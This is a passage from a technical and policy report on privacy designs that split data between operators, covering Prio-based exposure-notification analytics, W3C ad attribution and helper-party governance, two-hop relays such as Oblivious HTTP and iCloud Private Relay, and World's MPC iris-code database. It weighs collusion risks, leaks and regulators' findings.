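The phone flipped digits before it split them, so some noise would have remained even if the aggregators had pooled their shares. How much it would have helped depends on epsilon, which Apple and Google set at 8. The phone flips each digit with probability

1 / (e^8 + 1) = 1 / 2,982, or about 0.03 percent.

Colluding aggregators would therefore have seen the true digit 99.97 percent of the time. Suppose 1 in 100 phones displayed an alert of a certain level on a given day. Among 100,000 phones, about 1,000 would truthfully report a 1, and about 33 of the other 99,000 would report a 1 because of a flip. Anyone who saw a 1 in a particular report could be about 97 percent sure that the phone had displayed the alert, so the flips would have given hardly any protection.

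The same noise works much better when an observer sees only the total. In the example, the total would be about 1,033, and the observer cannot tell which 33 are flips. Since the health authority knows how often phones flip digits, it can subtract the expected number and recover a count of about 1,000. The actual number of flips varies by about 6 in either direction, which hardly matters for public health but is enough to obscure one person's contribution.

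Apple and Google calculate how much this strengthens the guarantee for the published totals. The last column of the table converts epsilon into the largest factor by which a total could change the odds that someone's phone had displayed an alert. According to Apple and Google, the chance that such a limit does not hold is less than 1 in 100,000.

| Reports in the total | Epsilon for the total, at most | Largest change in the odds |
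|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.00 | 2,981 times |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 2.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 10,000,000 | 0.06 | 1.06 times |

With 10,000 reports, phones flip only about three digits in each position, which is too few to hide anyone reliably, so the guarantee is no better than for a single report. A small state with few participants would have had much weaker protection than a large one, unless it waited for more reports.

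The low values in the table also depend on the two aggregators keeping their shares apart. If their operators had colluded, they would have had the individual reports, and epsilon would have returned to 8 however many people took part.

Stronger noise on the phone could have helped protect individual reports. At an epsilon of 1, phones would flip about 27 percent of the digits, so a single report would be weak evidence about its sender. But the typical error in a count from 100,000 phones would rise from about 6 to about 300, making a true count of 1,000 much less useful. Apple and Google used a higher epsilon, which kept the statistics accurate but left them relying almost entirely on ISRG and the National Cancer Institute to keep individual reports private.

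### The end of the service

The US government's public health emergency for Covid-19 ended on 11 May 2023. *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states* (Powers, 2023) reports that Apple, Google and the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which hosted the alert servers, stopped supporting key parts of the alert system that day. Most of the states that still used the system shut it down at the same time, which left no alerts for the analytics to measure there.

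ISRG announced in a notice on the page for its server code, *prio-server*, that ENPA was being turned off and that ISRG would no longer fix bugs in the software. It archived the code on 21 July 2023 but left it public for researchers, and pointed new users to DAP, which it calls "more secure and versatile". ISRG did not mention in the notice what happened to the aggregators' private keys or to any shares they still held.

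## Choosing helper parties for private advertising measurement

ISRG and the National Cancer Institute had no use for data about individuals' Covid-19 alerts. Operators with no stake in the data are harder to find for advertising, because many companies that could run the servers also sell advertisements, make browsers or rent out computers to advertisers. Browser makers and advertising companies have discussed the problem since 2022 in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. By late 2026 they had a detailed draft protocol, but it left each browser maker to decide which operators to trust.

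### Matching an advertisement to a purchase

Suppose a shoe shop advertises on a news site and a search engine, and wants to know which leads to more sales. Someone has to link each sale to an advertisement that the same person saw earlier on another website, a process advertisers call attribution. According to W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), companies have usually done this by giving each browser an identifier, often through cookies, and logging everything the browser did under that identifier. This let the shop count the sales from each advertisement, but it also gave advertising companies a record of people's browsing.

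The shop needs only two totals, one for each place where it advertises. AdExchanger's *Mozilla and Facebook submit yet another privacy ad tech proposal* reported that engineers from Mozilla and Meta had proposed Interoperable Private Attribution (IPA), a way to compute such totals with MPC. Three servers receive shares of each person's identifier, called a match key, and of the advertisements the person saw and the purchases they made. The servers link events that belong to the same person without seeing a match key. According to W3C TAG's *Early design review request* (2023), nobody can use the match key outside this system.

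The W3C's 2026 draft moves the matching into the browser:

1. The news site asks the browser to remember the advertisement. This record stays on the device.
2. When the person buys shoes, the shop asks the browser for a report. The browser looks through its records and writes a 1 for the news site and a 0 for the search engine. If the person saw neither advertisement, it writes two zeros.
3. The browser splits the numbers into shares, adds a Prio proof and encrypts one set of shares for each of two aggregators. It gives both encrypted sets to the shop, which cannot tell a 1 from a 0.
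4. The shop sends many such reports to the aggregators, which use DAP to add them up and return noisy totals.

This change reduces what dishonest operators could learn. In IPA, two of the three could have pooled their shares to read people's match keys, along with every advertisement and purchase submitted for matching. In the newer design, both operators would have to collude, and they would rebuild only the 1s and 0s in the reports. But the shop often knows who bought the shoes and receives that person's report, so anyone with the shop's records and both operators' private keys could link those values to named buyers.

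### Who could be a helper

IPA's designers call the server operators helper parties, or helpers. (In DAP, "Helper" means only the second aggregator.) Ben Savage of Meta, posting as benjaminsavage (2022), described them as three companies, at most one of which could be malicious. The maker of the browser or phone operating system would choose companies it trusted "to not intentionally collude". That test does not cover court orders, mergers or intruders.

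Another participant asked who the three companies would be. Taubeneck (2022), in *What parties will participate in helper party networks?*, replied that the technical proposal deliberately left this open, and asked the group to discuss it as a policy question. He mentioned ISRG's Divvi Up as a notable effort of this kind, and said Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, might be interested. He also relayed Alex Cone's doubt that a public cloud company would turn down computing work for advertising. Cone was probably right, but a company that takes the work for the revenue also has a reason to keep advertisers happy.

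ISRG was the most convincing candidate and had relevant experience. In April 2022, Geoghegan (2022) had referred the group to the exposure-notification analytics and ISRG's code for them. But ISRG could fill only one of the three helper positions. Taubeneck (2022) wrote that even if all three helpers were very much like ISRG, the aim would still be to avoid having to trust any single one.

Browser makers, the obvious choice to vet the helpers, have interests of their own. Google makes Chrome and earns most of its money from advertising. W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026) lists six editors of the W3C draft, two each from Google, Meta and Mozilla. Mozilla is less neutral than it may look. A critical blog post, *"Privacy-Preserving" Attribution*, points out that Mozilla bought the advertising technology company Anonym less than a month before it added attribution software to Firefox.

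In March 2023, Martin Thomson of Mozilla explained that Mozilla had considered running a helper but was not inclined to (Thomson, 2023). He wanted several browser makers to form a group that would approve and oversee a common set of helpers, modeled on the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules for website certificates. He saw a conflict of interest if a browser maker both ran a helper and belonged to this group, because it would be overseeing itself.

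Such a group could also remove a helper that broke the rules. This would be easier than removing a certificate authority, because users would not run into broken websites and only advertisers would notice. But removal only stops new reports from reaching the helper. It cannot recover shares the helper has already passed on.

Under the W3C draft, the site that wants the totals chooses one of the services the browser supports and has to reach an agreement with it, which presumably includes a fee. The service's operators would then have to withhold individual reports from their own customer, as ISRG does with its subscribers. If several services competed for the same advertisers, each would have a reason to accommodate them.

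### The Firefox trial of 2024

Mozilla nevertheless planned to run one of the servers when it added an attribution prototype to Firefox 128 in 2024. According to Mozilla's blog post *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, Firefox would encrypt one share of each report for Divvi Up at ISRG and the other for Mozilla, then send both through a relay run by a third company, Fastly, to hide people's network addresses. Divvi Up and Mozilla would each add noise to their own total and send it to the advertiser.

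Mozilla was also the advertiser in this test, which was planned to cover only advertisements for its VPN service on its own site for web developers. Mozilla would have made the browser, shown the advertisement, sold the product, run one aggregator and received the result. This was a cautious way to test the software, because no outside advertiser could use it. The W3C would have learned little from the test about how to choose helpers for companies that do not trust each other.

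Mozilla switched the feature on by default. On 25 September 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority. According to noyb's *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024), Mozilla had not informed users or asked for their consent, and people could turn the feature off only in a sub-menu. The group wanted Mozilla to explain the data processing, delete any data it had processed unlawfully, and ask people to opt in.

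On a later help page, also called *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, Mozilla says that the feature was "never activated" and that it later removed it, so there may have been nothing to delete. Mozilla says delays had made the experiment too late for its results to help the W3C, and does not mention the complaint as a reason. If this account is right, noyb was wrong to claim that Firefox was tracking people with the feature. Its objection to the default still stands, because Mozilla had chosen the setting for its users before any test began.

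### Google's Aggregation Service

Google went further and put a divided system, the Aggregation Service, into operation as part of Privacy Sandbox, its programme to replace tracking cookies in Chrome. Two organisations, called coordinators, each held part of the key needed to read the reports. A single machine added up the reports, which were not split between servers.

1. Chrome or an Android phone encrypts a report with a public key that the coordinators supply.
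2. An advertising technology company collects the reports. It runs Google's summing program in a hardware enclave, a sealed area of a computer that is meant to keep even the person operating the computer from seeing or changing what happens inside.
3. Each coordinator checks that the enclave is running an approved version of the program. If it is, the coordinator releases its part of the decryption key.
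4. The enclave decrypts the reports, adds them up and returns a noisy summary. The coordinators record which groups of reports it has processed, so that the company cannot submit them again and again to average out the noise.

The coordinators on Amazon's cloud were Google and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture (2023) says that Google contracted it for the role and that it began full operation on 25 September 2023. Accenture promised to comply with policies under which Google would have no special access to the keys. Google says in *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* that it chose Accenture for its record as a trusted service provider and its security expertise.

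Google disclosed less about the arrangement on its own cloud. It had promised to announce an independent coordinator there later. A status table in Google's *Aggregation Service* lists an unnamed "independent party" as one of the coordinators on Google Cloud. Outsiders could therefore assess Google's partner on Amazon's cloud but not its partner on Google Cloud, where independence mattered more because Google also owned the machines.

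The split also protected reports less than it does in Prio, where neither aggregator ever has a readable report. Once both coordinators had released their parts of the key, the enclave could read every report in the job, so a flaw in the enclave could have exposed them without any collusion. Talwar, McMillan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

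Google had further power through the software. According to the documentation, also titled *Aggregation Service*, Google released each version of the program and the coordinators kept the list of approved versions. Outsiders could rebuild a version from the public source code and confirm that it matched Google's release, but this did not show that the code was safe. Accenture's separate key protected people against a harmful update only if Accenture examined updates before approving them, and its announcement does not mention doing so.

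### What the auditors checked

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group's *Public Report Google Privacy Sandbox Aggregation Service and Coordinator* describes an assessment of the web services, reviews of the architecture and cryptography, and a simulated attack on the whole system. Google quotes the firm as finding no flaws in the design and no significant issue that would give anyone a complete key. NCC Group retested Google's fixes in spring 2023 and found that they resolved all the problems in its report.

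The review of the technology was substantial, but it could not show how Accenture would behave as an operator, because the retest came months before Accenture took up its role in September. The simulated attacker was a malicious advertising technology company, and the web services assessment assumed an outside attacker. Neither exercise tested what would happen if staff at Google and Accenture agreed to combine their parts of the key.

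Google's *Coordinator Service Additional Terms of Service* also offers little assurance. It disclaims any promise that the service will be secure and extends Google's limits on liability to the coordinators. These terms apply to the companies that use the service, not to the people whose reports the keys protected.

Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement* (2026) reports that Google had scaled back much of Privacy Sandbox less than a year earlier, including the Attribution Reporting API, the Chrome feature that produced reports for the Aggregation Service. Google continues to support the W3C's work. Advertising companies may still have encrypted reports after such a system closes. Those reports stay unreadable only if at least one coordinator has destroyed its part of each key or continues to guard it.

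### Leaving approval to each browser

The W3C's draft of 10 September 2026 defines only one way to add up reports, DAP with two aggregators. Browser makers must decide which services they trust. The W3C suggests that they could set up approval programmes similar to those for certificate authorities, but considers such programmes outside the standard's scope. Thomson's proposal for joint oversight has therefore become optional for browser makers.

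In August 2026, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a panel of engineers that reviews new standards, objected that the privacy guarantee depends on how the aggregators are governed, which the draft leaves out. Thomson replied that the same is true of website certificates, and "somehow we stagger onward". He argued that a specification can only state the requirements, and that the W3C is not set up to enforce them.

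One TAG member answered in October that website certificates have substantial governance and the aggregators do not. The comparison is also weak because a certificate authority's mistake often leaves evidence when an attacker presents the false certificate to someone's browser, whereas two aggregators could pool their shares without revealing anything to anyone else. An approval programme modelled on the one for certificates would need stronger checks on the operators themselves, since it could not rely on outsiders to notice a breach.

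Besides collusion, it would also have to check that the operators add the right amount of noise and refuse to count the same report twice. The draft sets a minimum batch of 20 reports, but Thomson says the privacy analysis does not depend on this minimum, which could almost as well be 1. A site might already know the other 19 reports, as in a Sybil attack, so people's privacy depends on the noise. The amount of noise depends on limits that each browser maker sets for itself. Thomson says browser makers wanted to be able to compete on these limits.

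Some critics think browser makers would have too much power. James Rosewell of the Movement for an Open Web, an industry pressure group, told Digiday that the design could concentrate influence over measurement in browser companies. Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C’s Attribution API* reports that the W3C overruled formal objections to the working group's charter, some of which concerned conflicts of interest. Aram Zucker-Scharff of *The Washington Post*, who co-chairs the group, responds that everything it does is public. Public meetings let outsiders follow the standard's development, but would not show them how a browser maker later picks its aggregators.

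How to choose the helper parties was still an open question when the TAG last discussed the draft on 23 November 2026. It had not finished its review, and the working group was still preparing changes.

### Whether people should be asked first

Even the strictest approval programme would not settle whether a browser may take part in advertising measurement without asking its user. Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, argued that Mozilla had accepted the advertising industry's claim to a right to track people. He also doubted that attribution in the browser would replace cookies, and expected it to become another form of tracking. The TAG raised a similar point about the W3C draft, finding that participation by default with an opt-out does not meet the consent standard in the W3C's own privacy principles.

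Mozilla argued that the relay, the aggregation and the noise together make the data anonymous under European law. In 2014, the Estonian privacy regulator had accepted a related argument about secret shares. But noyb's complaint also concerns an earlier step, when the browser records which advertisements a person has seen. Separating ISRG from Mozilla does not settle whether Firefox should have kept that record.

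The designers reply that each person gives up very little and that other people benefit. Better measurement makes advertising more valuable, which helps pay for websites that are free to read. Thomson compared this to progressive taxation, because people who buy more of the advertised goods contribute more. He conceded in 2023 that the benefits to users are "indirect, at best" and might never arrive. A TAG member added that if Firefox and Safari offer advertisers nothing, websites may tell visitors to use Chrome, where more tracking is possible.

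Thomson also denies that the draft requires participation by default. He says it explains why a browser maker might choose that default but leaves the decision open. People must be able to opt out, and a website cannot punish them for it, because their browsers still send reports, but with only zeros in them. This protects people who opt out, but it would work equally well if the feature were off until people agreed to it.

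The W3C's remaining argument for including everyone is accuracy. The aggregators add the same amount of noise however many people take part, so the noise distorts a small total more than a large one. The W3C expects them to add Laplace noise once, which has a standard deviation of √2 divided by epsilon if each sale adds at most 1 to the total. The table assumes 1,000 sales that followed an advertisement.

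| | Everyone takes part | One person in ten takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the total | 1,000 | 100 |
| Typical error at epsilon 1 | 1.4 sales, or 0.14 percent | 1.4 sales, or 1.4 percent |
| Typical error at epsilon 0.1 | 14 sales, or 1.4 percent | 14 sales, or 14 percent |

If people were asked first and nine out of ten declined, the shop could still compare its advertisements at an epsilon of 1, the draft's default for a report. Measurement would lose more of its usefulness for small advertisers and for those that spread their privacy budget over many questions. The people who agreed might also shop differently from those who declined, which would bias the result.

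## Separating who a user is from what they send in two-hop relays

Secret sharing works for totals, but a search engine or a map service has to read a request before it can answer, so some companies instead protect requests by passing them through two servers. The first server receives the sender's network address but cannot read the request, which it forwards without the address to a second server that can. If the two operators combine their information, they can tell who asked for what.

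### One request through Oblivious HTTP

*RFC 9458* (Thomson and Wood) defines Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard for sending single requests this way. Suppose a phone asks a map service for the streets around a clinic. The phone first needs the address of a relay and the public key of a gateway, the server that decrypts requests for the map service.

1. The phone encrypts the request with the gateway's public key and fresh random numbers, so that even two identical requests look different. It sends the result to the relay.
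2. The relay removes anything that could identify the phone and forwards the encrypted request to the gateway.
3. The gateway decrypts the request and fetches the map. Thomson and Wood generally assume that one organisation runs both the gateway and the map service.
4. The gateway encrypts the map with a key derived from the request, so that only this phone can open the reply.
5. The relay passes the reply back to the phone.

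| | Relay | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's network address | Yes | No, only the relay's address |
| Request and reply | No, only their size and timing | Yes |
| Which requests come from the same phone | Yes | Only if the requests themselves show it |

The relay forwards the encrypted bytes unchanged, so if both operators keep copies, they can match every decrypted request to an address. If they keep only the times, they can still match many requests when traffic is light.

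The gateway reads every request in full, whereas neither Prio server can read any individual report. Thomson and Wood accept this because Oblivious HTTP is simpler and cheaper, though they describe Prio as more robust. Mozilla invested in both for Firefox. It considers Oblivious HTTP more flexible, and Prio suitable for data that might itself identify someone.

### What leaks without collusion

Anyone who can watch the traffic on both sides of the relay can try to match messages by time. The match is obvious if the relay forwards only one request in a given second, but a thousand requests give a thousand candidates, so a busy relay protects people better than a quiet one. The relay can also delay messages to mix them with others, but users then wait longer for their replies.

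The size of an encrypted message can help an observer guess what it contains. In Thomson and Wood's worked example, a 25-byte request grows to about 80 bytes when the phone encrypts it. A longer request would grow by the same amount, so any observer, including the relay, can work out the original length. If the map around the clinic is unusually large, the relay's operator may be able to guess which map the phone received. Phones and gateways can make this harder by padding their messages.

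The gateway has other ways to recognise people. A cookie or login name in the request defeats the purpose of the relay. The gateway could also give one phone its own public key and then recognise every request encrypted with it, so phones need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. If the gateway reports an abusive request and the relay blocks the sender, the gateway also learns that later requests come from other people.

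The relay has less power on its own. It can refuse to forward a request or send the same one twice, but it cannot read or alter the contents. The app's developer could leave the relay out, much as Mozilla could bypass ISRG by changing Firefox.

### Who runs each server

Companies have divided the two roles in different ways:

| Service | Knows the user's address | Knows the request or the site |
|---|---|---|
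| iCloud Private Relay | Apple | Akamai, Cloudflare or Fastly |
| Oblivious DNS in Private Relay | Apple | The DNS operator, such as Akamai |
| Oblivious HTTP in Firefox | Fastly | Mozilla |
| Private Cloud Compute | An outside company | Apple |

Private Relay, part of Apple's paid iCloud+ subscription, carries all browsing in Safari and unencrypted traffic from other apps. Apple's *iCloud Private Relay Overview* (2021) describes the operators of the second relay only as some of the world's largest content delivery networks, which deliver websites from servers close to visitors. Three of these companies have written about their role for their own customers. Knox's *Powering and Protecting Online Privacy* (2022) explains that Akamai built a second-relay service. Cloudflare's *iCloud Private Relay* describes what Cloudflare's relays can see, and Iyengar's *iCloud Private Relay and what it means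 for customers* confirms that Fastly takes part.

Private Relay carries whole connections, while Oblivious HTTP handles single requests. Private Relay's second relay can see the website's name, but it cannot read the pages if the website encrypts them, as most do. It also receives the user's approximate location. Apple's relay converts the user's IP address into an area of about 800 square kilometres, which the phone passes on to the second relay. Users can choose to reveal only their country and time zone.

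Both relays must verify that a user has paid without identifying the user. Apple therefore checks the account and issues tokens with a blind signature, so it signs each token without seeing it and cannot recognise it later.

Oblivious DNS protects a device's lookup of a website's numerical address. The device encrypts the lookup and sends it through Apple's relay to a DNS server, which does not see who asked. Knox lists such a DNS service among Akamai's contributions. However, the device can include its subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses that contains its own, to get an answer that suits the local network. The DNS operator then learns roughly where the user is on the internet.

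Some traffic bypasses Private Relay. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Find Three Ways Apple Traffic Can Bypass iCloud Private Relay* describes a flaw involving passkeys, which replace passwords. A website can trigger a passkey request that Apple's operating system sends directly, which reveals the user's real IP address to the site. This can happen without the user logging in or either relay operator doing anything wrong.

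Mozilla engaged Fastly to run an Oblivious HTTP relay for Firefox when it engaged ISRG for private sums. ISRG later added a gateway to Divvi Up so apps could submit their shares without revealing their network addresses to the aggregators. In *Oblivious HTTP now available on Divvi Up*, Geoghegan (2024) tells subscribers to find a trusted company, such as Fastly or Cloudflare, to run the relay. Divvi Up cannot run it because ISRG would then see both the network addresses and the contents of requests at the gateway.

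Google planned a two-hop proxy for Chrome called IP Protection. According to Google, it would hide users' addresses from listed third-party domains that load content on the pages they visit. The Hacker News' *Google Adds IP Protection to Incognito* (2025) reports that Google intended to introduce it in Chrome's Incognito mode in the third quarter of 2025. Chavez's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025) announced on 17 October that Google would retire it and nine other technologies. Chavez gives the same reasons for all ten, low adoption and feedback about their expected value, and does not name any relay operators, so the decision is weak evidence about whether two-hop relays are practical.

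### A relay in front of Apple's AI servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. An outside relay has the user's address, while Apple's servers read the request. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) describe the relay's operator only as a third party and note that privacy holds as long as Apple and this operator do not exchange address information.

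That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the requests themselves can identify people. Dittmar and colleagues found that devices send emails to Apple's servers for summarising, and an email often contains its owner's name. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore also requires the servers to keep no user data after they reply, not even in logs. Apple publishes the programs that run on the servers so that researchers can examine them, but researchers cannot rebuild the programs from source code to check that the two match.

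Devices prove they may use the service with tokens, which also have weaknesses. Each request comes with a one-time token and a long-lived token encrypted for the server. Dittmar and colleagues found that the server handling the request can link the two tokens, and so tell which requests belong together. The researchers could also use the same one-time token two to five times before it stopped working.

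These flaws do not directly reveal the user's identity, since Apple signs the long-lived tokens blindly. Devices also choose servers at random, which makes it harder for one compromised server to collect a particular person's requests. But if someone collected a person's emails from several servers, linking them would make it easier to identify that person. The relay cannot prevent this because it hides only the user's IP address.

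### Paid suppliers with several roles

In Private Relay, Apple chooses the second operator, which is supposed to keep Apple from learning which websites people visit. Akamai describes its part as a managed service, which suggests that Apple pays for it, although neither company states a price. A paid supplier has a commercial reason to do what Apple asks. *Measuring the Performance of iCloud Private Relay* found that speed depends heavily on which company runs the second relay, so Apple also has a reason besides independence to prefer one supplier to another.

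Akamai, Cloudflare and Fastly serve many other customers, so they depend less on Apple than a small contractor would. They also risk losing those customers if they secretly pass on browsing records. But unlike the Danish growers' association, they have no conflict with the other operator, Apple, over the data.

Apple describes a policy of keeping few logs, and Mozilla relies on Fastly's reputation. Neither Apple's overview nor the announcements by Knox and Mozilla mention a contract that forbids the two operators from combining their logs. Such contracts may exist, since companies rarely publish agreements with suppliers, but users cannot judge them without seeing the terms.

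The same few companies appear in several of these services. Fastly runs a second relay for Apple and a first relay for Mozilla, so it handles site names in one service and users' IP addresses in the other. Most of the names and addresses belong to different people or activities, so Fastly could not simply link them. Still, a single intruder or court order could expose both.

Akamai may have a more direct overlap, because it runs a second relay and, according to Knox, also supplies computing infrastructure for Private Relay. Knox does not say which parts of the service use it. *Towards a Tectonic Traffic Shift* (2022), a study of Private Relay's effect on networks, describes the operators of the two relays as separate. But Apple claims only to operate the first relay's software, and does not name the owner of the machines. If Akamai owned some of them, a user's traffic could pass through its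 network at both relays, and Akamai could try to match it by time and size without Apple's help. Knox writes that Akamai keeps data and operations separate so that no single party can see the whole path. If Akamai does carry traffic at both relays, users depend on one company's internal rule, although Apple promises them two separate operators.

A content delivery network that runs the second relay may also host websites that users visit through it. Suppose someone logs in to a shop the company hosts, then visits a medical site through the same relay. The company can read the shop's traffic because it delivers the shop's pages. If it can tell that both connections belong to the same session, it could link the customer's name to the medical site without learning the customer's IP address. An operator could rule this out by keeping its relay and hosting businesses strictly separate, or Apple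 could route each connection through a relay company that does not host the site.

Adding more relay companies would reduce this concentration, and Apple designed Private Relay so that new ones can join. In Oblivious HTTP, however, the gateway can see which relay a request came from, so dividing users among ten relays leaves each user hidden among fewer others.

### Less to coordinate and less to keep

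A relay takes far less effort to set up than an MPC server. The operator can adapt ordinary web software, provided it does not add the user's address to forwarded requests, as some programs do by default. The relay does not have to store data for a later calculation. If it fails, the phone can try again or use another relay, whereas the hosts of the Estonian student study had to restart all three servers together.

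The two operators still need to cooperate somewhat, because thousands of users behind one relay can look like a single attacker to the gateway. Thomson and Wood expect the gateway's operator to accept more traffic from the relay in return for limits on what each user can send. Each request also travels through an extra server, which costs money and can slow the reply. For a service that has to answer people one at a time, this overhead is modest compared with that of computing the answer on secret shares.

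Keeping data only briefly also limits what the operators can reveal if they later decide to collude. They can match every new request to its sender, but they can match older requests only with the data they kept. If the relay deleted the addresses, the gateway's old requests remain anonymous unless their contents identify someone. Two aggregators, by contrast, have to store their shares at least until they have added them up.

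According to Apple, Private Relay's logs contain no unique identifiers and too little information to connect a user with the sites they visited. Apple does log the account name and time when it issues a token, but says nobody can match these to connections. If both operators follow this policy, an intruder or a court would find little about past browsing, though a court could still order them to start keeping more records.

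If the relay secretly stores encrypted requests, anyone who later obtains the gateway's private key could decrypt them and match them to users' addresses, even if the gateway has deleted its logs. Thomson and Wood recommend that gateways replace their keys regularly and delete the old ones, which makes any stored requests from earlier periods unreadable.

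## Keeping shares for years in World's iris-code database

World, formerly called Worldcoin, has to keep its data for as long as it operates, whereas a relay can delete a request once it has passed back the reply. World issues World IDs, which let people prove online that they are human and have registered only once. To stop anyone from registering twice, World compares each newcomer's eyes with those of everyone already registered. By March 2026 it had verified nearly 18 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Taceo Network enables private shared state for hosting sensitive parts of workflow*.

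Since May 2024, World has split its stored iris codes into shares held on different servers. Thieves have a long time to collect the shares, because people cannot change their irises as they would a stolen password.

### Comparing one person with millions

World photographs people's eyes with a device called the Orb, which converts each iris into an iris code of 12,800 bits. A second string, the mask, marks bits to ignore, for example where an eyelash covered the iris. Two scans of the same eye differ slightly, so the servers treat two codes as a match if the proportion of usable bits that differ is below a set limit.

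Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, explain how three servers can do this with shares. Two of the five researchers worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, which runs the project and partly funded the work. They write a binary 1 as −1, a binary 0 as 1, and a digit to ignore as 0. For codes of only six digits, a comparison might look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
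|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Stored code | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Product | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The total is the number of digits that agree (4) minus the number that differ (1). For a given number of usable digits, a higher total means the codes are more alike.

The servers hold each digit in Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. In arithmetic modulo 97, the third position could look like this:

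| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the new digit, −1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Share of the stored digit, 1 | 21 | 41 | 61 |
| Product | 84 | 78 | 78 |

Multiplying two straight lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Its height at zero is 3 × 84 − 3 × 78 + 78 = 96, which is −1 modulo 97. All three servers therefore have to take part in a comparison, as in the Danish auction, but any two could read a stored code by pooling their shares, because two points determine a line.

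Each server adds up its 12,800 products before it exchanges anything. For a database of a million codes, this cuts the traffic at this stage from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The servers then check whether the total is above the limit, without revealing the total.

Bloemen and colleagues suggest a final step that merges all the answers into a single yes or no, so that nobody learns which stored code matched. The security firm Least Authority audited the program for Tools for Humanity, which develops World's technology, and reported that it left this step out (*SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report*, 2024). Someone who saw the separate answers could have recognised which registered person had come back.

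### Fast servers in one data centre

Checking one person involves 62 codes, because the servers compare both eyes at 31 slight rotations each. Bloemen and colleagues tested the system on three machines of a type Amazon rents out, each with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The machines checked 32 people against 4.2 million stored codes in 1.94 seconds, or 4.29 billion code comparisons per second. One core of an ordinary processor performed about 690,000 per second.

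World's own figure looks much lower. Its 2025 announcement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), gives a speed of up to 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" per second. World may be counting pairs of people instead of pairs of codes. At 62 code comparisons for each pair of people, its figure would equal up to 3.1 billion code comparisons per second, close to the researchers' result. Both figures come from people involved in the project.

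This speed depends on very fast connections. Bloemen and colleagues estimate that checking ten people per second against ten million codes would take 130 gigabytes of traffic per second, so they expect the servers to be in the same data centre. Least Authority warned that putting them together on one company's cloud makes them less independent.

At two bytes for each digit of the codes and masks, one server's shares for 18 million people would take up about 1.8 terabytes, little enough for a dishonest employee to carry out on a portable disk.

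### From two related companies to outside operators

World has changed its operators since 2024, and the evidence about them varies in quality:

| | May 2024 | Autumn 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Tools for Humanity, Worldcoin Europe | Worldcoin, Tools for Humanity, a third not yet chosen | Nethermind, University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST, UC Berkeley |
| Threshold | Two of two | Two of three | Two of three, if World kept the audited scheme |
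| Cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Not reported |
| Evidence | Regulator's investigation | Auditor's discussions with World | World's announcement |

The first version split the codes only in storage. BayLDA (2025), the data protection authority for private companies in Bavaria, where Worldcoin Europe is based, reports that each newcomer's code reached Tools for Humanity unsplit. Tools for Humanity passed it on to Worldcoin Europe, and each company compared it with its own shares. Tools for Humanity then added the two results to get the number of digits that differed.

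This may have let Tools for Humanity work out stored codes without the other company's shares. Suppose two new codes are identical except that one has a 1 where the other has a 0. If the code with the 1 is further from a stored code, the stored digit must be 0. Real codes differ in many places, but with enough codes Tools for Humanity could solve a set of equations for the stored digits. There is no sign that it did so, and the later protocol prevents this by keeping the distances secret.

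In 2025 World handed the servers to outside organizations. Neither its foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs one any more, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The new operators include Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and three universities, one of which is KAIST in South Korea. The universities are in different countries and have reputations to protect, so they are far more convincing as non-colluding operators than two companies from the same project.

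The announcement names four operators, but the published protocol has three servers. Biometric Update reports that Nethermind stores the database and that all four run the computation. If Nethermind held two servers' shares, it could read every iris code on its own. Outsiders can't rule this out until World says who administers each server and where that server's shares are stored.

Biometric Update also does not report who pays the operators. Each server needs eight H100 processors, which are expensive, so World may well cover the cost. World would then be the customer of the organisations that are supposed to keep the codes from it.

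World developed the software with several companies, including Inversed Tech and TACEO, which had received a grant from World. TACEO's chief executive, Lukas Helminger, says in Biometric Update's *Taceo CEO sees market for distributed biometrics processing coming together* that independent operators run the computation and that none holds the full data set, but he is describing his own company's product. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale* confirms that the company worked on the design and the server software. The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* reports that Nethermind and the Czech Technical University help run TACEO's own network, but this does not show that the university holds any of World's shares.

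Least Authority carried out the main independent audit of the software. It found that the program implemented the algorithms correctly, but it did not examine the servers in use. It also warned that the protocol has only semi-honest security, so a single server that departs from it could compromise the whole system. World was considering hardware enclaves to prevent this. The audit predates the outside operators, so it does not cover how they run their servers.

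### What the Bavarian authority decided

The Worldcoin Foundation argued that European data protection law did not apply to the shares because they were not personal data. BayLDA disagreed, partly because the first two operators were not independent. Both had to follow the foundation's instructions, and one was its subsidiary. Their contracts set a penalty for combining shares, but it was payable to the foundation, which could have waived it. Both also used Amazon's cloud under a standard contract with no such penalty.

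The foundation replied that it was not allowed to combine the shares and that nobody could plausibly break into both databases. BayLDA pointed to an attack on Microsoft in which intruders stole a master key for its cloud.

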